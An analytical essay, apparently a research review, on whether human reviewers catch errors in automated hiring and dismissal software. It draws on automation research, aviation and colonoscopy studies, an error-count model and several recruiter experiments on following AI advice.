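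People can also misunderstand a system that is working properly. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, cite the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. An HR specialist could make a similar mistake by entering 60 to keep the top 60% of applicants when the software treats the number as a minimum score. The software would apply the setting correctly, so there would be no fault to trigger an alarm.

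### Whether unused skills fade

Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only through practice and feedback. She worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned during years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The first specialists in a crisis-judgement role would be in the same position, because they may have read thousands of CVs while their replacements may have read only the unusual ones.

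#### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use and graded their flying. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

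The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although few practised without automated aids. They had much more trouble with mental tasks that the flight computer usually handles, such as keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next. Only one pilot completed all the navigation tasks without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

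The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would have identified them. Although all 16 pilots said that something was wrong when an altimeter lagged, five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

The pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight about 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when it was not. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. Casner told Inside Science that the problem gets worse as automation becomes more capable, because this pushes the pilot further away from it.

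Nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, which is an important weakness of the study. Their navigation may have declined, or it may never have been as good as their handling of the controls. The sample was also small, and the simulator copilot withheld advice that a real copilot would give.

#### Doctors who used AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Once introduced, it was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations without it in the three months before and the three months after.

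The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of unassisted examinations (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

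However, the clinics' work changed during the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics with more room for patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

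The results with AI are also inconclusive. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors' skills may have declined and the AI only partly made up for it, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither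 change was statistically significant, but some of the less experienced doctors performed so few examinations after the removal that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Pedersen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Relying on the software may have made the Polish doctors less attentive while they had it, without destroying their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study and calls that evidence an early signal.

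Neither colonoscopy study tested what happens when people stop doing the work. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and when they used it they still handled the camera and made the decisions. Specialists kept only for crisis judgement would stop handling ordinary cases altogether. The pilots are a closer comparison, because the flight computer did almost all of their navigation and none of them practised the older method. The specialists would therefore probably lose some of their judgement, but nobody has shown this for personnel work or knows how large the loss would be.

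Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. An employer could likewise have specialists decide some ordinary cases every week. She warned that training can't simulate unknown faults, and that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get so little practice. An employer that adopts the emergency-only role to save staff time would have to spend some of that time on practice.

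### How a reviewer can absorb the blame

A person who cannot control a system may still be useful to the organisation that runs it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, which stalled the aircraft. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned,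 so the correct action appeared to cause the problem. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish does not deny that they made mistakes, but she points out that the certification rules covered only the autopilot, which met the standard if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The rules did not cover whether a person could realistically use that time. The autopilot had worked correctly by this standard, so only the pilots could have failed.

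Elish tells a similar story about the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. They had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they used to infer it was misleading, but early headlines still blamed human error.

An HR specialist could end up in the same position. Suppose a company says its specialist is "in command" of 10,000 hiring decisions, but the escalation trigger sends the specialist only 200 of them. If one of the other 9,800 turns out to be discriminatory, the company can say it had put a person in charge. Because the trigger worked as configured, the specialist appears to be at fault, despite never having seen the case. Routine review can produce the same result if a manager has to approve more cases than anyone could read.

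Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. She expects people to blame the operator mainly right after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A faulty hiring filter also usually comes to light slowly, if at all. A reviewer is therefore more likely to be blamed for a single notorious dismissal than for years of wrongful rejections.

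### What carries over to employment

Employers usually have more time than pilots. They can withdraw a rejection or postpone a dismissal while a specialist spends an afternoon reading the file and speaking to the manager. The slower decisions that Endsley and Kiris measured would often do no harm in employment. Delay can still do harm, because vacancies fill and a suspended driver loses income from the first day. But a specialist can usually recover the context that a pilot has to do without.

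Mistakes are much harder to notice in employment decisions than in flying. Almost all of Casner's pilots noticed each fault, because the instruments disagreed or the control column shook to warn them of a stall. When software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant gets an email, the employer hires somebody else who does the job well enough, and neither has any reason to think the software made a mistake.

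The harm is also spread over many people. The deaths in an air crash happen together, and investigators look for the cause. If a tool wrongly rejects 500 applicants, each loses one chance at a job, and few have enough at stake or enough evidence to bring a claim. Someone would have to compare their cases to see the pattern, and the applicants usually don't know one another.

Recruiters also get little of the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary for learning. They can see how the people they hired turned out, but never how well a rejected applicant would have done. This is also true when they review decisions routinely, so they may have had less skill to lose than pilots or doctors.

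Dismissals are easier to monitor than the early sifting of applicants, because there are fewer of them and a dismissed employee knows what has happened and can object. A person kept for crisis judgement might therefore catch mistakes in dismissals better than mistakes in early sifting. Yet Italy and California require a person for dismissals but not for early sifting, where mistakes are hardest to notice.

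### Counting the errors under each arrangement

These problems make keeping people only for emergencies look like a poor choice, but routine review has faults too. To see what the choice between them depends on, suppose software makes 10,000 decisions about applicants and 500 of them are wrong.

Of 10,000 cases, 500 are wrong. In a crisis-judgement role, the reviewer sees only the 200 cases that the escalation trigger flags, which include 50 of the errors. The reviewer has time to investigate and corrects 60% of those 50, or 30, leaving 470 errors. Under routine review, the reviewer sees all 10,000 cases, is tired, and corrects only 30% of the 500 errors, or 150, leaving 350.

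| | Crisis-judgement role | Routine review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the reviewer sees | 200 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 50 | 500 |
| Share of those that the reviewer corrects | 60% | 30% |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 150 |
| Errors left | 470 | 350 |
| Errors left if the reviewer also overturns 1% of the correct decisions they see | about 472 | 445 |
| Errors left if the reviewer also overturns 2% of the correct decisions they see | 473 | 540 |

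The specialist is twice as good at correcting errors but leaves more of them uncorrected, because 450 of the 500 errors never reach the specialist. Training would not solve this, since even a perfect specialist would correct only the 50 errors they see.

The trigger is better than chance, since one in four of the cases it flags is wrong, compared with one in 20 overall. An employer that looked only at the flagged cases might be pleased with it, but it flags just 10% of the errors. If neither reviewer ever overturns a correct decision, the trigger would have to flag half of all errors, or 250, for the specialist to match the 150 that routine review corrects, assuming the specialist still corrects 60% of them. At the same accuracy, the trigger would have to flag 1,000 cases to find those 250 errors, and a specialist with five times as many cases might no longer correct 60% of the errors in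 them.

#### When reviewers make things worse

Reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. Let *f* be the share of the correct decisions they see that they wrongly overturn, and suppose it is the same in both arrangements. Under routine review the reviewer sees all 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 9,500*f* new errors. In the crisis-judgement role the specialist sees only 150 correct decisions, which adds 150*f*. Routine review leaves fewer errors if:

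350 + 9,500*f* < 470 + 150*f*

This simplifies to 9,350*f* < 120, so *f* must be below about 1.3%. A reviewer who overturns one in 100 correct decisions still does better under routine review, but one who overturns two does worse. Above about 1.6%, routine review leaves more than 500 errors, and the employer would do better letting the software decide alone. Such small rates matter because most of the software's decisions are right.

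The calculation gives every error the same weight, which is often unfair. A reviewer who wrongly puts an unsuitable applicant through to an interview wastes an hour of the employer's time, while a suitable applicant wrongly rejected by the software may miss out on a job. An employer that gives more weight to wrongful rejections should tolerate a higher *f* when reviewers are overturning rejections.

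#### Why employers rarely know these numbers

An employer knows how many cases the trigger flagged and how many decisions the reviewer changed, but the comparison depends mainly on things the employer doesn't know.

- **The total number of errors.** The employer would need to know which rejected applicants would have done well, and those people went to work somewhere else or nowhere.
- **The share of errors that the trigger catches.** To estimate it, someone has to look for errors among the 9,800 cases that the trigger did not flag.
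- **The share of errors that the reviewer corrects.** This requires cases for which the employer already knows the right answer, and testers have ways to create them.
- **The share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns.** A wrongful override looks like a rightful one in the records, because in both cases a person disagreed with the software.

A reviewer with a higher override rate can correct fewer errors. If *f* is zero, the specialist in the example changes 30 of 200 decisions, or 15%, while the routine reviewer changes 150 of 10,000, or 1.5%. The specialist's rate is ten times as high, but the specialist corrects only a fifth as many errors. If *f* is 1%, the routine reviewer makes about 245 changes, of which 95 are mistakes, but the employer sees only the total.

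The correction rates of 60% and 30% are also invented. Experiments with recruiters give some idea of how people respond to AI advice, but an employer would need figures for its own reviewers and software.

### Escalating the cases in which the software is uncertain

The best reply to this comparison is that it assumes a poor way of choosing when to involve a person. Software can often estimate how likely it is to be right, decide the cases where that likelihood is high, and pass the rest to a person. If the software and the person are good at different kinds of cases, they can do better together than either would alone.

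Suppose the software is confident about 9,000 of the 10,000 cases and gets 180 of them wrong. It is uncertain about the other 1,000 and gets 320 of them wrong, for a total of 500 errors. A specialist who decided every case would make 630 errors in the first group, through haste and inconsistency, and 200 in the second, or 830 in total. If the software decides the first group and the specialist decides the second, together they make 380 errors (180 + 200). Referring cases when the software is uncertain sends 64% of its errors to a person, compared with 10% in the earlier example.

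The result holds only if the software's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is wrong more often when its confidence is low. Distance from the cutoff is not always a good measure of confidence, since the software may have completely misjudged an applicant it scores at 20 out of 100. The specialist also has to be better than the software at the cases it defers, however well they do on the rest. If the specialist got 400 of the 1,000 uncertain cases wrong, the total would be 580 errors, more than the software makes alone.

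The specialist must also stay good at judging these cases. Bainbridge warned that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. A specialist who receives 1,000 difficult applications and no ordinary ones has more work than the one with 200, and less to compare them with. The employer has to give the specialist enough time for the difficult cases and enough ordinary work to maintain their judgement.

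Most importantly, deferral does not catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. In this example, 180 of these errors remain however good the specialist is, because the software never escalates those cases. Requiring the software to be more confident before it decides alone would send the specialist more borderline cases, but the errors made with the most confidence would be the last to reach the specialist.

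These errors may also fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. Software that learned from recruiters who consistently rejected applicants with career gaps could reject such applicants with high confidence, so their cases would rarely reach the specialist. The specialist would see a variety of difficult cases and no sign of the problem. Someone would have to review a sample of the software's confident rejections to discover it.

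## What controlled experiments show about recruiters and AI advice

Employers rarely know how many of the software's mistakes their reviewers correct, or how many new ones the reviewers introduce. Researchers can measure both in an experiment because they control the advice each person sees and often know the right answer in advance.

In two experiments, people were an unreliable check on the software, for different reasons. HR and banking professionals in a European Commission study followed AI advice barely more often than if they had tossed a coin, whereas members of the public in an American study copied a biased tool almost exactly.

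### The European Commission's study of 1,411 professionals

The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also played a game in which they received money from a lender, saw it triple, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had performed.

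The researchers then trained software to predict that performance. A "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. It also predicted more accurately who would do well in the hiring task (91.3% against 84.5%), although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants.

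In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from HR and half from banking, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant on each characteristic and overall. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. Participants' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed, and the HR professionals earned about €6 on average.

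#### How often they followed the advice

The Commission's summaries give different impressions of the result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was fair.

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most of them would have earned significantly more by accepting every AI recommendation, but those who had AI earned no more than those who didn't.

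The advice had some influence, as the professionals were more likely to choose the applicant with the better grade when applicants had the same characteristics. But the fair AI's grades influenced them no more than the generic AI's did. The professionals also did not direct their scepticism at the AI they knew to be discriminatory, where it would have protected applicants.

#### What happened to discrimination

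Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The effect on gender is striking because the professionals rarely followed the advice. Software that influences only a few choices in every hundred can still change which group is disadvantaged, and someone checking those choices one at a time would see nothing suspicious.

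Before making any choices, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices to the same extent whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers found no sign that people used a fair AI's grades as a baseline and then discriminated more precisely, as they had worried, or that a fair AI made people rely less on their own preferences.

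The payment scheme limits what one can conclude about the generic AI. It rewarded the professionals for choosing applicants who performed well, and the generic AI seemed to predict performance better because it used gender and nationality. Someone who corrected for the AI's preference for men may have lost money. The experiment shows how people behave when they know about a bias and have no financial reason to correct it. Many recruiters are probably in that position, but an employer that rewarded them for finding bias might get a different result.

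#### What the professionals said afterwards

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues invited participants to interviews and small workshops, and 13 volunteered. These volunteers thought their job was to represent their employer's point of view, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. The researchers conclude that reviewers often go along with an AI's biases when these fit the organisation's norms and objectives.

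This is a problem for laws that depend on whether a reviewer has the authority to change a decision, because a recruiter may have that authority on paper and still believe using it against the company's wishes is not part of the job.

The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they could not judge its recommendations without knowing how earlier decisions had turned out. They were more willing to accept its help with trivial decisions than with important ones, and believed they could assess an applicant's particular circumstances better than it could. Supporters of a crisis-judgement role would divide the work in much the same way. However, the main experiment gives little reason to share the volunteers' confidence, since the professionals would mostly have chosen better performers by deferring to the AI. The interviews covered only 13 volunteers, so they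 can suggest explanations for the results but cannot show how common these attitudes are.

### A tool that favours one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how closely people follow an AI tool as its racial bias becomes more severe. The 528 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Most had little or no hiring experience.

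For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were about equally well qualified: two White men and two men who were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the participant's group. The researchers indicated race through names and membership of student or cultural associations. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard the answers of anyone who wasn't paying attention. A participant who chose three of the four qualified applicants had to favour one race by choosing two of its applicants and only one of the other's.

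Participants received no recommendations for the first job. For the other three, they saw unbiased, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, one kind per job, in random order. The researchers set the moderate bias to match the preference for White applicants they had measured in three real language models, and reversed it for some participants. The severely biased recommendations included both applicants of one race and neither of the other.

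The table shows how often the tool favoured White applicants, and how often participants did.

| Recommendations | Tool favoured White applicants | Participants did so for high-status jobs | Participants did so for low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
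| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% | 14% |

The participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no advice or even-handed advice. When the tool was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its bias, with no significant difference between the two. They measurably resisted only severe bias, and even then their choices differed from the tool's by just 9 to 15 percentage points.

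These results are strong evidence that a tool's bias can pass through a human reviewer, but weaker evidence that the reviewers were careless. The qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants needed some reason to leave one out, and the recommendations provided it. No single choice was wrong on its own. Participants also had little chance to notice a pattern, because each saw only three sets of recommendations, one of which was even-handed. A recruiter who used the same tool for a year would have more chance to notice it, but only if someone counted the recommendations.

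The researchers discarded 15% of the original responses because the participant chose the unqualified applicant, so the results come from people who read the résumés well enough to reject him.

#### Whether doubts about the tool helped

Participants who rated the recommendations as poor after the task had still been influenced by them. For high-status jobs, recommendations severely biased against White applicants made these participants 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants than they were without advice.

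People who said the tool's recommendations were unimportant to them resisted severe bias only when it matched common stereotypes. When the tool recommended White applicants for high-status jobs and other applicants for low-status ones, these people's choices changed by an average of 4%. When it reversed the stereotypes, their choices changed by 49.3%. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to dismiss a bias they recognise. Reviewers trained only on familiar stereotypes may therefore be unprepared for a tool that discriminates in an unexpected way.

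Hiring experience made no detectable difference to the choices. This analysis was exploratory, however, and very experienced recruiters might still behave differently.

#### Taking an implicit association test first

About half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

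Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase by 13% the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs. But none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant. The researchers found only a broader relationship between task order and job status.

That relationship appeared in all the conditions, including the one without AI. The test may have made people choose less stereotypically in general, but the experiment does not show that it helped them resist the tool. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. An employer would be unwise to rely on a five-minute test to protect against biased software.

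### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A better tool could make people less careful, since its faults may be harder to notice when it makes fewer mistakes. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 freelance recruiters, who believed they were doing ordinary paid work for a consultancy.

Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and those with an AI were told how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and he analysed the other 32. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average,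 plus up to $20 for accuracy.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

These figures exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and they allow for differences in the recruiters' backgrounds.

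#### Why a better tool might produce worse decisions

Dell'Acqua explains the idea with a simple model. A recruiter can accept the AI's advice at no cost, or investigate at a cost of *C* and find out for certain whether the applicant is good. A correct decision is worth 1. Let *P* be the probability that the applicant is good, given the AI's advice. The recruiter should investigate only if:

*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

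Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the advice leaves the recruiter 70% sure that an applicant is good, investigating is worth the effort and leads to the right decision. If a better AI makes the recruiter 85% sure, investigating is no longer worth the effort, so the recruiter accepts the advice and is wrong 15% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter behaves rationally and saves some effort.

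The same model implies that algorithm aversion is helpful, because a recruiter who underestimates the AI will investigate more often. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. The recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time without AI, so their investigations were much less reliable than that.

#### How strong the result is

The paper's main claim is that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI made worse assessments than those with the 75% accurate one, but the evidence is thin. The two groups differed by only one percentage point on the decision whether to interview someone, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

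A larger difference appeared on a ten-point scale that also took account of how confident the recruiters were. The scale ran from wrong and extremely confident to right and extremely confident. The group with the less accurate AI scored about 7.4 and the other group about 7.2, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis. Dell'Acqua chose both measures before the experiment, so he did not invent the scale to get a result, but only one of them supports his claim.

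The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than any other group, while those with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The less accurate tool seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better tool making them lazy. The groups opened similar amounts of information about each applicant, so the extra time probably went into thinking about that information.

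Much of the benefit of the less accurate AI came from more experienced recruiters. They also made more mistakes with the perfect AI because they were more willing to disagree with it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He points out that Dell'Acqua described the two tools to recruiters in different words as well as with different percentages. The better AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have responded to the wording, in which case an employer could make them more careful by describing a good tool more cautiously. The paper was still unpublished when Collins wrote, and it does not justify choosing less accurate software.

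### Trusting the software too much and too little

Automation bias and algorithm aversion sound like opposites, but the same person can accept wrong advice and reject good advice in a single afternoon.

Dell'Acqua's figures for the 85% accurate AI make it possible to estimate how often each happened. Out of 100 decisions, recruiters followed the AI in about 74 and overruled it in 26. Accepting all its advice would have made 85 decisions correct, but the recruiters got only about 74 right. Their overrides must therefore have spoiled about 11 more decisions than they corrected. That works out as follows:

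| | Recruiter followed the AI | Recruiter overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (85 cases) | 67 | 18 |
| AI was wrong (15 cases) | 7 | 8 |

The recruiters caught about half of the AI's errors, a respectable result for people who spent 19 seconds on each application. They also rejected more than a fifth of its correct recommendations. Because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, rejecting correct recommendations did more harm than catching errors did good. To break even while still catching eight errors, the recruiters would have had to reject no more than about 9% of the correct recommendations.

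This split is approximate. The same calculation for the 75% accurate AI implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time without help, so the published rates of following the AI may not be directly comparable with the accuracy figures. The result for the perfect AI is clearer, because every override was a mistake. Recruiters knew that it was right more than 99% of the time and still overruled it in about 15% of cases.

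Even a careful recruiter may accept an AI's error if nothing in the application suggests that the AI was wrong, so accepting an error does not by itself prove automation bias.

#### When people follow and when they overrule

The Commission's researchers describe their participants as averse to algorithms, and the low rate at which participants followed the AI's advice supports this. Yet the generic AI turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. The researchers' explanation is that participants overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they already preferred, and were more willing to follow the generic AI when it shared their preferences. A reviewer's own preferences can therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as to accept bad advice.

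People's stated opinions of AI are also a poor guide to how they use it. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could end up accepting its inconsistent recommendations. The participants in Wilson's experiment who thought the tool was poor behaved similarly.

The contrast between the Commission's professionals and Wilson's participants probably has a related cause. The professionals chose between applicants who differed in age, education, income and other respects, and they had just written down which of these they cared about. Wilson's participants had four minutes to choose between almost equally good applicants. People seem to rely on a tool when they have little other basis for choosing, and to overrule it when they have a strong view of their own. The experiments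 differed in many other ways, including their participants and how they measured influence, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

If this is right, a reviewer will be least independent in close cases, which are often the ones that software would pass to a specialist because its output is uncertain.

#### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a wider meta-analysis, statistically combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising for creating content.

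Combining people with AI also tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern. They were right 72% of the time alone and the AI was right 85% of the time, but together they were right only 74% of the time. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

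That conclusion is reasonable when a task has one measurable goal and the tool's accuracy is known, but hiring decisions seldom meet either condition. The recruiters were predicting scores on a maths test, and Dell'Acqua had told them to ignore everything else that might make someone a good engineer. An accuracy figure also may not reveal discrimination. In the Commission's study, the generic AI was the more accurate of the two tools but also discriminated more. An employer that removed its reviewers would lose any chance of their noticing such discrimination.

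#### When people do catch a problem

Reviewers are not always passive. The recruiters who worked with the 85% accurate AI corrected about half of its errors. Noticing a bias also seems to help. In a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, 260 people assessed German and Turkish applicants with the help of a biased AI, and they relied less on its recommendations when they noticed the bias.

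However, the researchers had told the Commission's professionals that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the professionals still followed it as often as the fair one. Knowing about a bias in general may not be enough if a reviewer cannot tell which recommendations it has affected. The professionals had that information, because they could see separate grades for gender and nationality, but nobody had told them what to do with it. This makes their later request for guidance on overriding the AI more persuasive.

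### What the experiments cannot show

These experiments tested routine review, not a crisis-judgement role. Participants looked at every case they were given, along with the AI's advice if they had any. Nobody had to wait for an escalation trigger or decide an unusual case after weeks without seeing ordinary ones.

The results may still be relevant once a case reaches a specialist, since the software's score could influence the specialist as it did the participants. But a flag also suggests that the software may be wrong, which could make the specialist too ready to overrule it. To find out which effect is stronger, an experiment would have to compare the two arrangements using the same applicants and software.

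Another limitation is that the experiments were short. Wilson's participants spent about 25 minutes on the study, and Dell'Acqua hired his recruiters for an hour. The skill loss and fading attention that affect people who supervise automation would take much longer to develop, as would some improvements, such as learning from the applicants they hired.

The stakes were also small. Wilson's participants received $8.65 regardless of whom they chose, and a bad choice cost the Commission's professionals a few euros. No applicant in any of the three experiments lost a real job. People might take more care over a decision that affects someone's livelihood, but a recruiter at work may have hundreds of other applications to read and a manager who wants the vacancy filled quickly.

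The experiments also left out the personal risk of disagreeing with the AI. A recruiter who overrules the company's software may have to justify it to a manager, and will probably get the blame if the new employee turns out badly. Following the software is safer, because others can share the blame. The participants faced none of this, so they may have overruled the AI more freely than they would at work. The 13 professionals who put their employer's interests first are some evidence for this.

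In all three experiments, participants chose applicants or borrowers, and none involved dismissals. They had only a few facts on a screen and could not call a referee or ask an applicant to explain a gap. A reviewer who can question the employee and the supervisor before a dismissal could catch many more errors than the recruiters in these experiments did.

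## What studies of working systems show

Studies of recruiters at work are more realistic than experiments, because the recruiters have real vacancies to fill, targets to meet and months of practice with the same software. But researchers rarely know which decisions were right, so they have to judge the recruiters by other measures, such as the balance of men and women on a shortlist or how long new employees stay.

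### Recruiters who looked beyond the software's list

At the Danish job portal Jobindex, software recommends 100 candidates, whom recruiters can review or skip before searching the CV database by hand. Kaya and Bogers used this choice to compare recruiters, software and the two together. They analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates.

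Their measure is a woman's chance of being contacted by a recruiter, divided by a man's chance. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.8 means a woman was 80% as likely as a man to be contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked through the recommendations | 0.85 |
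| – candidates they took from the software's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found by searching | 0.88 |

The figure for software alone assumes that it contacted its top recommendations, in the same number as the recruiter contacted for that vacancy. Recruiters chose a more balanced group than that, with or without the recommendations. But recruiters who picked only from the software's list would have scored 0.79, slightly below colleagues who ignored the list. The best results came when recruiters used the list and then searched for people who were not on it, which a reviewer who can only approve or reject an output cannot do.

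Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters, so they could not just count the women on the list. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention explains the improvement. When recruiters searched without the recommendations, the ratio was 0.69 among candidates whose summaries they only saw and 0.81 among those they chose to contact. Recruiters are also told to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which may be why the ratio varied so much from month to month. This evidence is indirect, since nobody measured how carefully recruiters considered candidates.

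The advantage of combining people and software is less certain than the advantage of having people at all. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The software's top recommendations were more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70). Those averages imply roughly 0.68 for the vacancies where they didn't look. That difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 by which the combination beat recruiters working alone, so the kind of vacancy may explain much of the result. The paper's text gives the combination's advantage over recruiters alone as 0.063, but the averages in its table differ by 0.041.

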